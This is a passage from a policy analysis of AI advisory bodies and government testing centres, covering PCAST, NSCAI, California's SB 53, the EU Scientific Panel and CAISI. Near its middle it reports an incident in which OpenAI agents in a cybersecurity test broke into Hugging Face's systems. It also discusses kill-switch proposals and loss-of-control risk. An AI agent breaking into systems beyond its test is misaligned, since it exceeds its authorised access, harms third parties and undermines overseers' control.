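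Academics can judge whether a safety test measures what a company claims it does, and can study any publicly available model, but they usually cannot examine unreleased ones. PCAST's only university scientist, John Martinis, is a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, so he brings little direct knowledge of AI safety testing.

The AISSB's civil society members were well placed to report harm to people who never chose to use an AI system, such as job applicants rejected by software. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the testing group Humane Intelligence, also had experience finding faults in models from outside the companies that built them. The governor and the mayor knew what public services could realistically check before buying a system. They would have learned about faults in an unreleased model only if the company leaders on the board had told them.

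### The risk study that PCAST is to write

The report that the Super Intelligence Force requested from PCAST in October 2026 is to cover three areas of AI risk, which Gold lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both civilian and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". The last area includes whether people can keep control of advanced models, the question that worries many AI researchers most. The White House told the Associated Press in a November statement that Trump himself had commissioned the report.

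PCAST seems not to have published the study by early December. The study does not appear in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, on the task force's meeting of 12 November, or in CNA's coverage of the task force's talks with companies on 3 December. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, but it can extend its work, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. PCAST has roughly two months left to deliver the study if the task force wants to use it in its conclusions.

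Sacks, who co-chairs PCAST and takes part in the task force, suggested in September that fears of AI harming people were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He might be right, but a report he led would persuade few people who did not already agree with him if it found the risks small. The administration would find it hard to dismiss his report if it concluded that the risks were serious.

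Huang's case shows another difficulty with choosing people for the jobs they hold. His security clearance ended when he resigned from Nvidia. He returned as chief executive on 23 November, but three sources told CBS News that his clearance had not been restored 11 days later (*Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance*). If he is still on PCAST, he could have trouble contributing to any classified part of a study on cybersecurity or biological weapons.

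### Why governments seat company leaders

Mayorkas wanted the AISSB to produce guidance that companies would use. GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reports that after the board's first meeting in May 2024, he said its focus on the "practical application of AI" set it apart. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), the board was to advise the secretary, the operators of critical infrastructure, other private companies and the general public. Since the department could not order most of those companies to do anything about AI, it made sense to involve people who could change practice in their own firms.

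Company leaders also have knowledge that a government would otherwise have to obtain by voluntary agreement or by law. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, made a version of this argument when he joined the board. Help Net Security's *DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board to protect critical infrastructure* reports his point that AI can analyse threat information at scale and so help protect infrastructure from cyberattacks. A committee of only critics might have overlooked that benefit.

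The argument that members will carry out their own advice is weaker than it looks. The AISSB did not last long enough to show whether its members' companies would follow its framework, and Microsoft's response to the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that a company can act on advice it did not write. The argument that members bring first-hand knowledge is stronger, but a committee can also get that knowledge by calling executives as witnesses.

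### What critics fear

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, compared the AISSB's membership to foxes guarding a hen house. She was worried about capture, in which a public body drifts towards serving the industry it is meant to advise on or oversee. Capture can happen even when everyone is honest. A chief executive can sincerely believe that what is good for his company is good for the country, and officials who hear this at every meeting may come to agree.

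The summer before they joined the board, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had set up the Frontier Model Forum to develop their own standards for AI models, as Federal News Network notes. Their views would have reached the government without seats on the board, while smaller groups had fewer ways to reach it.

Who sits on an advisory body can also influence which risks a government considers, and the AISSB provides some evidence of this. After hearing from its members, Mayorkas said that the civil rights implications of AI were "part and parcel of safety". By contrast, none of the three areas in the PCAST study is about discrimination, privacy or jobs. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues in La Nación that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The comparison has limits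 because the two administrations have different priorities and the task force, not PCAST, chose the three areas. According to NDTV, the task force also plans to consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates, but they would still have less influence than members, who decide what to do with the comments.

Industry can get much of what it wants without a seat on an advisory body. The Revolving Door Project, a group that criticises corporate influence on government, argues that Trump gave in to industry pressure over his June 2026 order on testing advanced models. The final order cut the pre-release review period from 90 days to 30. If that is right, the companies influenced the order by pressing the White House directly, and changing PCAST's membership would not have prevented it.

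### What drug committees show about ties and votes

Nobody seems to have measured how financial ties affect advice on AI, but researchers have measured how they affect advice to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, then makes the final decision itself. The votes and many of the members' financial ties are public, so researchers can compare them.

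Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined the records of 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members were recused. For 76 meetings with votes on specific drugs, the researchers recounted the votes without the participants who had conflicts. Excluding them would have made the margin less favourable to the drug in most cases, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticised the drug industry's influence, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

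Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used a statistical model to analyze 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it that members with no ties had. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds of members with no ties. If members with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, the chance would be about 60% for the first group and 83% for the advisory board members. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ reliably from members with none.

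These results do not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may well hire doctors who already like its drug and would vote for it even without a fee. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a committee, since the votes lean towards the company in both cases.

The findings apply only partly to AI. The doctors' ties were mostly consulting work, research grants or investments, and about four in five of the consulting arrangements were worth $10,000 or less. A chief executive's tie to his own company is far stronger and usually exclusive, the kind of tie Pham-Kanter links to biased votes. The effect on AI committees is probably at least as large.

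Her more reassuring result, on members with ties to several competitors, probably does not help much here. When a committee votes on one company's drug, a member who also works for a rival has reasons to lean both ways. Nvidia and AMD compete for customers, but their interests are largely the same on questions such as whether the government should restrict chip exports, so having both on a committee would not cancel out that shared interest.

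The type of advice also differs. An FDA committee uses trial data to answer a specific question about one product. PCAST is to write a joint report on a broad subject, and such reports usually don't record each member's position on each point. Bias would be more likely to affect what the report omits, which a study of votes could not detect.

### Remedies and their limits

*Disclosure* is the easiest remedy. It helps when a tie would otherwise be hidden, such as a professor's consulting work for an AI company or an investor's stake in one. It adds little for Mark Zuckerberg, whose interest in Meta is already well known. Lurie's figures also show that a committee can routinely disclose conflicts and still let almost everyone vote.

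*Recusal* works best when a decision concerns one company. Even then, replacing the absent members can be hard, as it was at the Cyber Safety Review Board. Recusal would hardly work for a general study of AI risk. If everyone from industry withdrew from the initial PCAST, only Martinis would remain. The AISSB would have kept nine of its 22 members but lost everyone who ran a company that builds frontier models.

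The FDA's experience shows how hard it is to apply strict conflict-of-interest rules. A 2007 law limited how many waivers the agency could give to experts with conflicts, but Congress removed the limits in 2012 amid complaints that the agency could not fill its committees. AI may have an even smaller pool of independent experts. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined AI professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. A ban on all industry ties would exclude many of the academics who are supposed to balance the executives.

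*Seat quotas* guarantee certain groups a place. The FDA's drug committees have a consumer representative who can vote and an industry representative who cannot, so the industry can explain its position without deciding the outcome. In April 2025 the agency announced that it would also limit the appointment of regulated companies' employees as committee members wherever the law allowed. Eleven months later, the same administration gave executives most of the PCAST seats it filled. A quota for PCAST would have to be fairly large to make a difference, because even if Trump gave all 11 of the seats left open in March to people from outside industry, half of the full council would still come from business.

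*Open calls* for nominations can bring in people whom officials have never heard of. NAIAC invites nominations, whereas the Department of Homeland Security said in its AISSB notice that it was not seeking any. But even after an open call, the official who makes the appointments does not have to choose any of the nominees.

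## How advice reaches decisions

The official who chooses an advisory body's members is usually free to ignore their recommendations. A recommendation changes something only when someone with power over law, money or staff acts on it.

In March 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018, recommended that the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which promoted military use of AI, report directly to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included two short paragraphs of draft law to make the change. Nine months later Congress passed a defence act that made the director report to the deputy secretary instead of the department's chief information officer, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization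 Act 2021* (2021). This route from report to law was unusually short, and a recommendation can stall at several points along the way.

### Where recommendations stop

Some recommendations do not specify who should carry them out. The AISSB's framework had this problem because it proposed voluntary responsibilities for five broad groups. NSCAI largely avoided it by attaching a funding table that lists a department or agency for each item, and usually a sum. Officials could see at once which requests were meant for their department. The requests include $450 million more for AI research at the National Science Foundation and $2.5 million for a Pentagon course to teach recruiters about AI.

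Even a named official seldom has to respond. FACA makes an exception for committees that advise the president. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the president or his delegate must tell Congress either what he proposes to do about the recommendations or why he will do nothing. This rule would apply to PCAST's risk study if PCAST publishes it. But AI can change a lot in a year, and the act sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

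A recommendation can also stall because nobody has written the legal text. To turn "Congress should require audits" into a bill that legislators can vote on, somebody has to decide which companies need an auditor, who qualifies as one, how often audits should happen and what the penalty is for refusing.

A proposal also needs a sponsor, someone with a vote or an office who will work to advance it. Representative Jay Obernolte helped lead the House's AI task force, so its 89 recommendations of December 2024 had a potential sponsor from the start. Even so, he and Lori Trahan did not publish their discussion draft on frontier developers until 18 months later, and a discussion draft is only an early step toward a law.

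### A commission that drafted its own laws

Congress set up NSCAI for a fixed term in section 1051 of its defence act for 2019. Members of Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commissioners also included executives from Amazon and Oracle. NSCAI's *Final Report* describes the commission's task as making recommendations to the president and Congress, so the people who had picked the members would also receive their advice.

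The commission released its recommendations in stages. It published an initial report in July 2019 and an interim report that November, and from March 2020 it released recommendations as soon as it was confident in them. The commissioners thought that holding ideas back for a year would not serve the national interest. They also considered the congressional calendar. The March 2020 recommendations came out shortly after the president's annual budget request, while Congress was considering its defence and spending bills for the following year.

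The commission's staff wrote the draft law mainly for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets policy for the Pentagon. ETO, a project that tracks AI laws, notes that Congress treats these acts as "must pass" bills. A proposal that would otherwise wait years for its own vote can therefore become law as one section among hundreds. This route has become more important since the commission closed. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most of the federal AI legislation passed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has been part of the annual defence bill. The act for 2026 has 37 sections related to AI.

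The final report appeared in March 2021. Its 16 chapters came with "Blueprints for Action" that listed concrete steps for each department, and another appendix contained draft legislation. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the report to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* and said they had drafted laws and executive orders to help the president and Congress "move rapidly".

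Congress could still change the draft text. The commission's staff acknowledged this and deferred to congressional drafters on wording and policy. Two of the March 2020 proposals show what could happen next.

The commission wanted a steering committee on emerging technology so that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would plan together for threats such as AI-enabled weapons. Its draft would have established the committee, with the second-ranking officials of the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the national intelligence director's office as joint chairs. According to Stanford HAI, the enacted section only permitted the secretary of defense to establish such a committee. The members listed in the section are all from the Pentagon, and the section expired in October 2024. In its defence act for 2026, by contrast, Congress made a Pentagon committee on the future of AI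 compulsory.

The commission also proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers the computing power and data that only large companies could afford. Its draft would have created a task force to produce a roadmap within 180 days, after which an agency would take over and run a five-year pilot. Congress kept the task force but told it to investigate whether the resource was feasible and to propose a plan, so a second decision was needed before any researcher got access. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024, almost four years after the commission published its draft.

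### How many recommendations became law

Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for 2021, by the commission's own count. Tara Rigler, its former spokesperson, gave that figure in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), while ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* reports "over 19". No independent count seems to exist. The figure is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many recommendations Congress rejected, and a weakened provision counts the same as one enacted in full.

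The commission had less success with its bigger ideas. It asked for a Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president and a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government, but neither seems to have been created. It also wanted annual spending on non-defence AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Draft law can't do much to secure that funding, because a defence authorization act sets policy and Congress votes the money separately.

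Governments can also reverse changes they made on an advisory body's recommendation. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had reported to the deputy secretary of defense for little more than a year when the Pentagon merged it into a larger office in 2022. That office also reported to the deputy secretary at first, but in 2025 the Pentagon moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

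Better figures exist for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2019 defence act to work on cybersecurity. It also supplied draft law with many of its recommendations. After it closed, its leaders ran a successor project that reports each year on the status of those recommendations. CSC 2.0 (2022) found that nearly 60% of the original 82 were fully implemented or close to it. Progress later reversed, and Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, put the fully implemented share at 35%, down from 48% a year earlier. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations that had been fully implemented had lost that status. She blames staff turnover, budget cuts and a lack of stable leadership at the agencies involved.

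The project is the commission's successor and is grading the commission's own work, so the high early figures deserve some caution. It has less reason to invent a decline, although a decline does help its case for more action. On the looser measure of "fully implemented or close to it", the 2025 figure is 69%, still above the 2022 level.

NSCAI had no public tracker of this kind. It spent its last months on implementation and closed on 1 October 2021, when its legal mandate ran out. An end date focuses the work, but the people who know the recommendations best leave just as agencies start to carry them out. Schmidt dealt with this by funding a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the money came from a nonprofit led by his family, and that the commission's executive director and several of its staff joined the project. Mac Thornberry,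 the former congressman after whom Congress named the 2021 defence act, became one of the project's advisers.

The arrangement kept the expertise together, but it also let a rich man with investments in defence technology continue a public commission's work in private, without the open-meeting rules that had bound the commission. Critics had also disliked the commission's conclusions, and EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the final report did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. Whether it was good that the commission got recommendations into law therefore depended on one's view of the recommendations.

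### From expert report to California law

California's working group drafted no legislation, but its main ideas became law faster than most of NSCAI's. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. He asked three scholars, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, to help the state work out better rules. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report set out principles and took no position on any bill.

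Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, had already introduced a much narrower one, SB 53, early in 2025. In July he amended it to include several of the group's ideas. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a little over three months after the report came out.

The clearest link between the report and the statute is incident reporting. The working group recommended adverse event reporting, in which developers tell the government when something goes wrong, much as airlines and drug companies do. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Wiener added these requirements after the group had finished its work.

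The group also recommended evaluation by independent third parties, because a company that tests its own model has reasons to be lenient. The law adopted a much weaker version, under which large developers must disclose how far they use outside evaluators but do not have to use any.

Wiener's bill, SB 53, already protected whistleblowers before the group published even a draft of its report, which also recommends protecting them. The report therefore can't have been the source of the idea, though it may have made that part of the bill easier to defend. A scorecard would still show a recommendation that became law.

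California returned to some of this unfinished business in 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that on 23 September the governor named four people to advise on recommendations required by a recent executive order:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House chief digital officer;
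- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend;
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

The advisers are to consider whether the state should require frontier companies to embed independent third parties, who would verify the companies' safety frameworks and make their own assessment of safety evaluations. Such a requirement would go well beyond the disclosure rule in SB 53. The advisers are also to consider requiring a "kill switch", an emergency shutoff for frontier models. Goldman raised the more basic question of whether a model can be reliably shut down at all.

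Another part of the task is to update the definition of a critical safety incident so that it covers loss-of-control incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the company's systems. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack probably would not have qualified on that ground, although most people would expect a law on AI incidents to cover it. The original working group could hardly have accounted for an attack that had not happened yet, which is a good argument for consulting experts more than once.

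The advisers have a clear audience in the state's Government Operations Agency, which the order makes responsible for convening experts, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, and for speeding up two state laws on auditors. The legislature would presumably still have to vote on any new duty on companies. All four advisers praised the order or its aims when the governor announced their names. If California eventually requires embedded verifiers, that will be weak evidence that the advisers changed anyone's mind, because the governor had proposed the idea before he appointed them.

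### The EU panel's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act gives an advisory body a formal way to start an investigation, which none of the American committees has. The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum to support enforcement of the act. Members of both serve two-year terms and advise national authorities as well as the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

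The panel concentrates on general-purpose models. It advises on their systemic risks, on how to classify and evaluate them, and on supervision across borders. Its members must be independent of AI providers, so the company leaders who sat on the AISSB could not have joined it. Companies can give advice through the Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society groups. The forum deals with broader matters, such as technical standards and problems in applying the act. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity are permanent members, as are standards bodies.

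Under Article 90 of the act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model on either of two grounds:

- it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- it has reason to suspect that the model meets the act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", the category that carries the heaviest duties.

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer is supposed to notify the Commission. An alert can identify a developer that has not given this notice. It can also identify a model that used less computing power but is just as capable. This second use matters more as developers learn to train more capable models with the same hardware.

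The panel must give reasons for the alert, describe the facts and name a contact at the company. The Commission then informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and may use its enforcement powers to assess the matter. It can demand documents from the developer. The AI Office can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Where there is serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

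Article 90 allows the Commission to act on an alert but does not require it to. Still, an alert is a request for a specific decision, addressed to a named recipient that already has the legal power to make it. A report from NAIAC or PCAST has at most a named recipient.

It is not clear whether the panel has sent an alert yet. It has had little time to do so, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. An incident like the Hugging Face attack would be a plausible ground for an alert if the model involved were on the European market. The panel's access to information could be a bigger obstacle than its legal powers. If its experts want documents from a company, they have to persuade the Commission to request them. Usually only the developer knows the most worrying facts about a model, so the panel may often lack the evidence for a well-reasoned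 alert about the models that need one.

### Why the UN panel gives no recommendations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not try to influence decisions this directly. The General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create it. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, a Vietnamese newspaper, reported in February 2026 that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. The selection was meant to balance regions and sexes.

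The panel's job is to independently assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The General Assembly asked for an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and limited the panel to non-military uses. The report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum where governments discuss what to do. The first Dialogue was planned for Geneva in July 2026.

The distinction between assessing and prescribing comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which works under a similar rule. The practical reason for it is that the UN's 193 member states disagree about whether and how much to regulate AI. A panel that recommended licences for frontier models would immediately lose some governments' support, and those governments might then dispute its science as well. If the panel reports only what the evidence shows, governments that want opposite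 policies can at least use the same facts, which many of them cannot produce themselves. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the appointments a foundational step towards a global scientific understanding of AI, and the panel is supposed to let countries take part in the debate as equals whatever their technical capacity.

It is hard to tell whether the panel makes a difference. It makes no recommendations, so nobody can count how many of them governments have adopted, as was possible with NSCAI. Its influence would have to show up indirectly, for instance if negotiators stopped arguing about whether a risk exists and started arguing about who should pay to reduce it. That would take years to see, and one report a year is also slow for a field in which the most capable model can change within weeks.

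| | NSCAI | California working group | EU Scientific Panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Created by** | Act of Congress, with an end date | Governor | AI Act | UN General Assembly |
| **Addressee** | President and Congress | Governor and legislature | AI Office and national authorities | All member states |
| **Form of advice** | Reports with draft laws and orders | Principles, without draft law | Technical advice and qualified alerts | Assessments of evidence |
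| **Who decides** | Congress, the president and departments | Legislature and governor | European Commission | Each government |
| **Known result** | 19 recommendations in one act, by its own count | Several ideas in SB 53 | Unclear so far | Hard to measure by design |

### How often a drug regulator follows its advisers

Nobody has good figures on how often governments follow advice about AI, but researchers have compared the votes of the FDA's advisory committees with the agency's later decisions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined all 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that 22% of the agency's final actions went against the committee's recommendation. In three quarters of these disagreements the FDA was stricter than its advisers, for example by declining to approve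 a product the committee had supported.

The FDA was more likely to disagree with a divided committee than with a united one, and it disagreed more often about safety measures than about new approvals. Media coverage, public speakers and members' conflicts of interest had no measurable effect on how often the agency and its advisers disagreed. This is consistent with the finding that financial ties are associated with favourable votes, because such ties can shift a committee's vote without changing how the FDA treats that vote.

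*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found closer agreement. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. The disagreements followed the opposite pattern, with the agency more often approving a drug that its advisers had rejected.

Much of that difference probably comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang's team stopped tracking the drugs a year after the vote, while Daval's team followed them until November 2022. After one year, the FDA had approved 85% of the new drugs with a positive vote and declined to approve 88% of those with a negative one. By November 2022 it had approved 97% of the first group, but also a third of the drugs whose latest vote was negative. Many of those later approvals followed new evidence that the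 committee had not seen, so they were not always a rejection of its advice. A rate of uptake therefore depends quite heavily on when it is measured, as do the cybersecurity commission's figures.

The agency has been asking for advice less often. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. A high rate of agreement looks less impressive if officials choose which questions to ask. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later review, takes the pattern as a sign that the agency uses committees for public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. That may be right, but meetings are also expensive to prepare, and the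 figures alone are not enough to tell the two motives apart.

These rates are probably close to the highest that can be expected for AI. The FDA usually has to decide soon on the question it put to the committee, whereas no official is waiting for PCAST's risk study to make a decision. The EU's qualified alert is the closest thing in AI policy to the FDA's procedure, although the EU's experts choose when to raise the question.

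### What goes with uptake

In the cases where advice was taken up, someone with the power to decide wanted an answer. NSCAI's readers in Congress had a defence bill to finish, Newsom had vetoed one bill and needed another, and the FDA had an application to rule on. The advice also arrived early enough to inform the decision.

Draft text seems to help, but it isn't necessary if a capable sponsor is ready to write the law himself, as happened in California. It matters more when the advisers have dozens of small proposals, since no legislator will draft 19 sections for someone else's report. Specificity helps for much the same reason. The Pentagon reporting line survived almost intact because it cost little, it concerned one official, and Congress could pass it in a few lines.

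Requiring officials to respond to recommendations would also be useful, though there is little evidence about the effects of such a duty in AI policy. Officials could still reject a recommendation, but outsiders could tell whether they had considered it or nobody had read it.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and the advisory bodies differ in more than their design. NSCAI argued for spending more on defence technology to stay ahead of China, which both parties already supported. A commission that also drafted laws, with the same timing, might have had no influence if it had recommended licences for AI developers.

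### Why uptake does not prove influence

Officials find it easiest to accept advice to do what they were planning to do anyway. In March 2020, NSCAI recommended that the government double its spending on non-defence AI research. The president's budget had already proposed doubling it by 2022, as the commission noted in its letter. The commission wanted the money sooner, but if spending had doubled by 2022, it would have been very hard to tell how much the commission had contributed.

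The commission's former spokesperson told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress of its plan for such a bureau in June 2019, a month before the commission published its first report. The commission therefore did not give the department the idea, though it may have helped a stalled plan move forward.

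Several advisers can also claim the same success. Stanford HAI, a university institute, says it had a leading role in shaping the law on the National AI Research Resource, which NSCAI had recommended and drafted. Both claims could be true, but adding up the successes each group reports would count that law twice.

The drug data have the same weakness. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement: the committees persuade the FDA, they correctly predict what it was going to do, or the agency sets them up in a way that favours the answer it wants. Approved drugs with a positive vote were typically approved 74 days later, while those with a negative vote typically waited 700 days. The votes may have influenced the timing, but a drug with weak evidence would tend to get both a negative vote and a slow approval even if the FDA ignored the committee's advice.

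Better evidence of influence would come from cases where officials publicly committed to one course, then changed it after receiving contrary advice. California's incident reporting rule comes fairly close, because Wiener's bill did not contain it before the working group reported. But others had been proposing the same rule for years, and Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. The group's report may have mattered most as a sign of what that governor would accept.

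## Government centres with permanent technical staff

A technical centre can obtain a new AI model and test whether it could break into a company's network, while a committee has to ask the developer. The centre reports the result to the developer, to other parts of government and sometimes to the public. Its staff can also run the same test on the next model and see what has changed, which is hard for a committee that meets a few times a year.

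CAISI and UK AISI both get unreleased models by agreement, because neither can order a developer to hand one over. Several people besides the developer can stop a test from happening or from having any effect.

### What a test involves and who can refuse

The first step is a voluntary agreement between the centre and the developer, which the developer can decline to sign. The US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to major new models before and after release. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details of new CAISI testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. It is unclear whether the agreements themselves changed.

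A centre can test some models without asking permission, because anyone can download and run a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in autumn 2025. It compared them with leading American models and examined their possible implications for national security, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

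The developer of an unreleased model decides which version the centre gets, when, and for how long. These choices greatly affect the results. A tester with two days can try fewer attacks than a tester with a month. Testing a version with its usual safeguards shows how hard they are to get around, but it may not show what the model could do without them. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on review before release did not change the developer's control over access, because developers can still refuse.

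The centre then needs people who can run the test, and some of them may need security clearances, because only someone with access to classified information can check whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerously accurate. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. Part of the answer is that private evaluators can do much of the same work, but usually not the classified part.

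The developer normally receives the results first, which gives it time to fix a fault before release, but it can also ignore them. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic safety documents credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities but list none from CAISI. This suggests that the British testers contributed more to those launches, though CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the companies chose not to include.

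Officials elsewhere in government can also ignore the results, or decide before hearing from the testers. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who took part in the first White House discussions of Anthropic's Mythos model, none of whom worked at CAISI. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

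Publication is the last step and the easiest to block. Developers usually insist that the centre keep trade secrets out of public reports. The centre's superiors can also forbid it to publish at all, as happened to CAISI in June 2026.

### From safety institute to CAISI to CAISSI

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and both governments published the results.

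Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025 but kept the institute. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk. The new mission emphasised risks that the centre could demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also got more work on foreign models and the job of guarding American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

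The centre's work changed less than its name. Representative Jay Obernolte said in January 2026 that it had many of the same functions under both administrations. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined under Biden. The centre therefore kept at least some of its expertise through a change of party, which the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees could not do.

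The administration had not decided what it wanted from the centre. At the January hearing Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that CAISI should concentrate on standards, because that is what NIST does well. Standards take years to write and agree on. By the summer the White House was worried about models that could carry out cyberattacks, and it needed test results quickly.

The change to CAISSI followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the use of "super intelligence". NIST took the order literally. The day after the order, it revised its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which still describes ordinary work on AI, including research, testing, guidelines and standards. Unlike the renaming of 2025, this one does not seem to have brought a new mission.

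### The US centre's troubles in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI and left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible. According to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year because it would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

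Putting a developer's former employee in charge of testing that developer's models raises a reasonable worry about conflicts of interest. The usual remedy would be for a former Anthropic employee to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models. A government that rules out everyone who has worked at a leading AI company will have few people left who know how these models are built.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over about a week later and resigned in July. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*, Fall was the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year.

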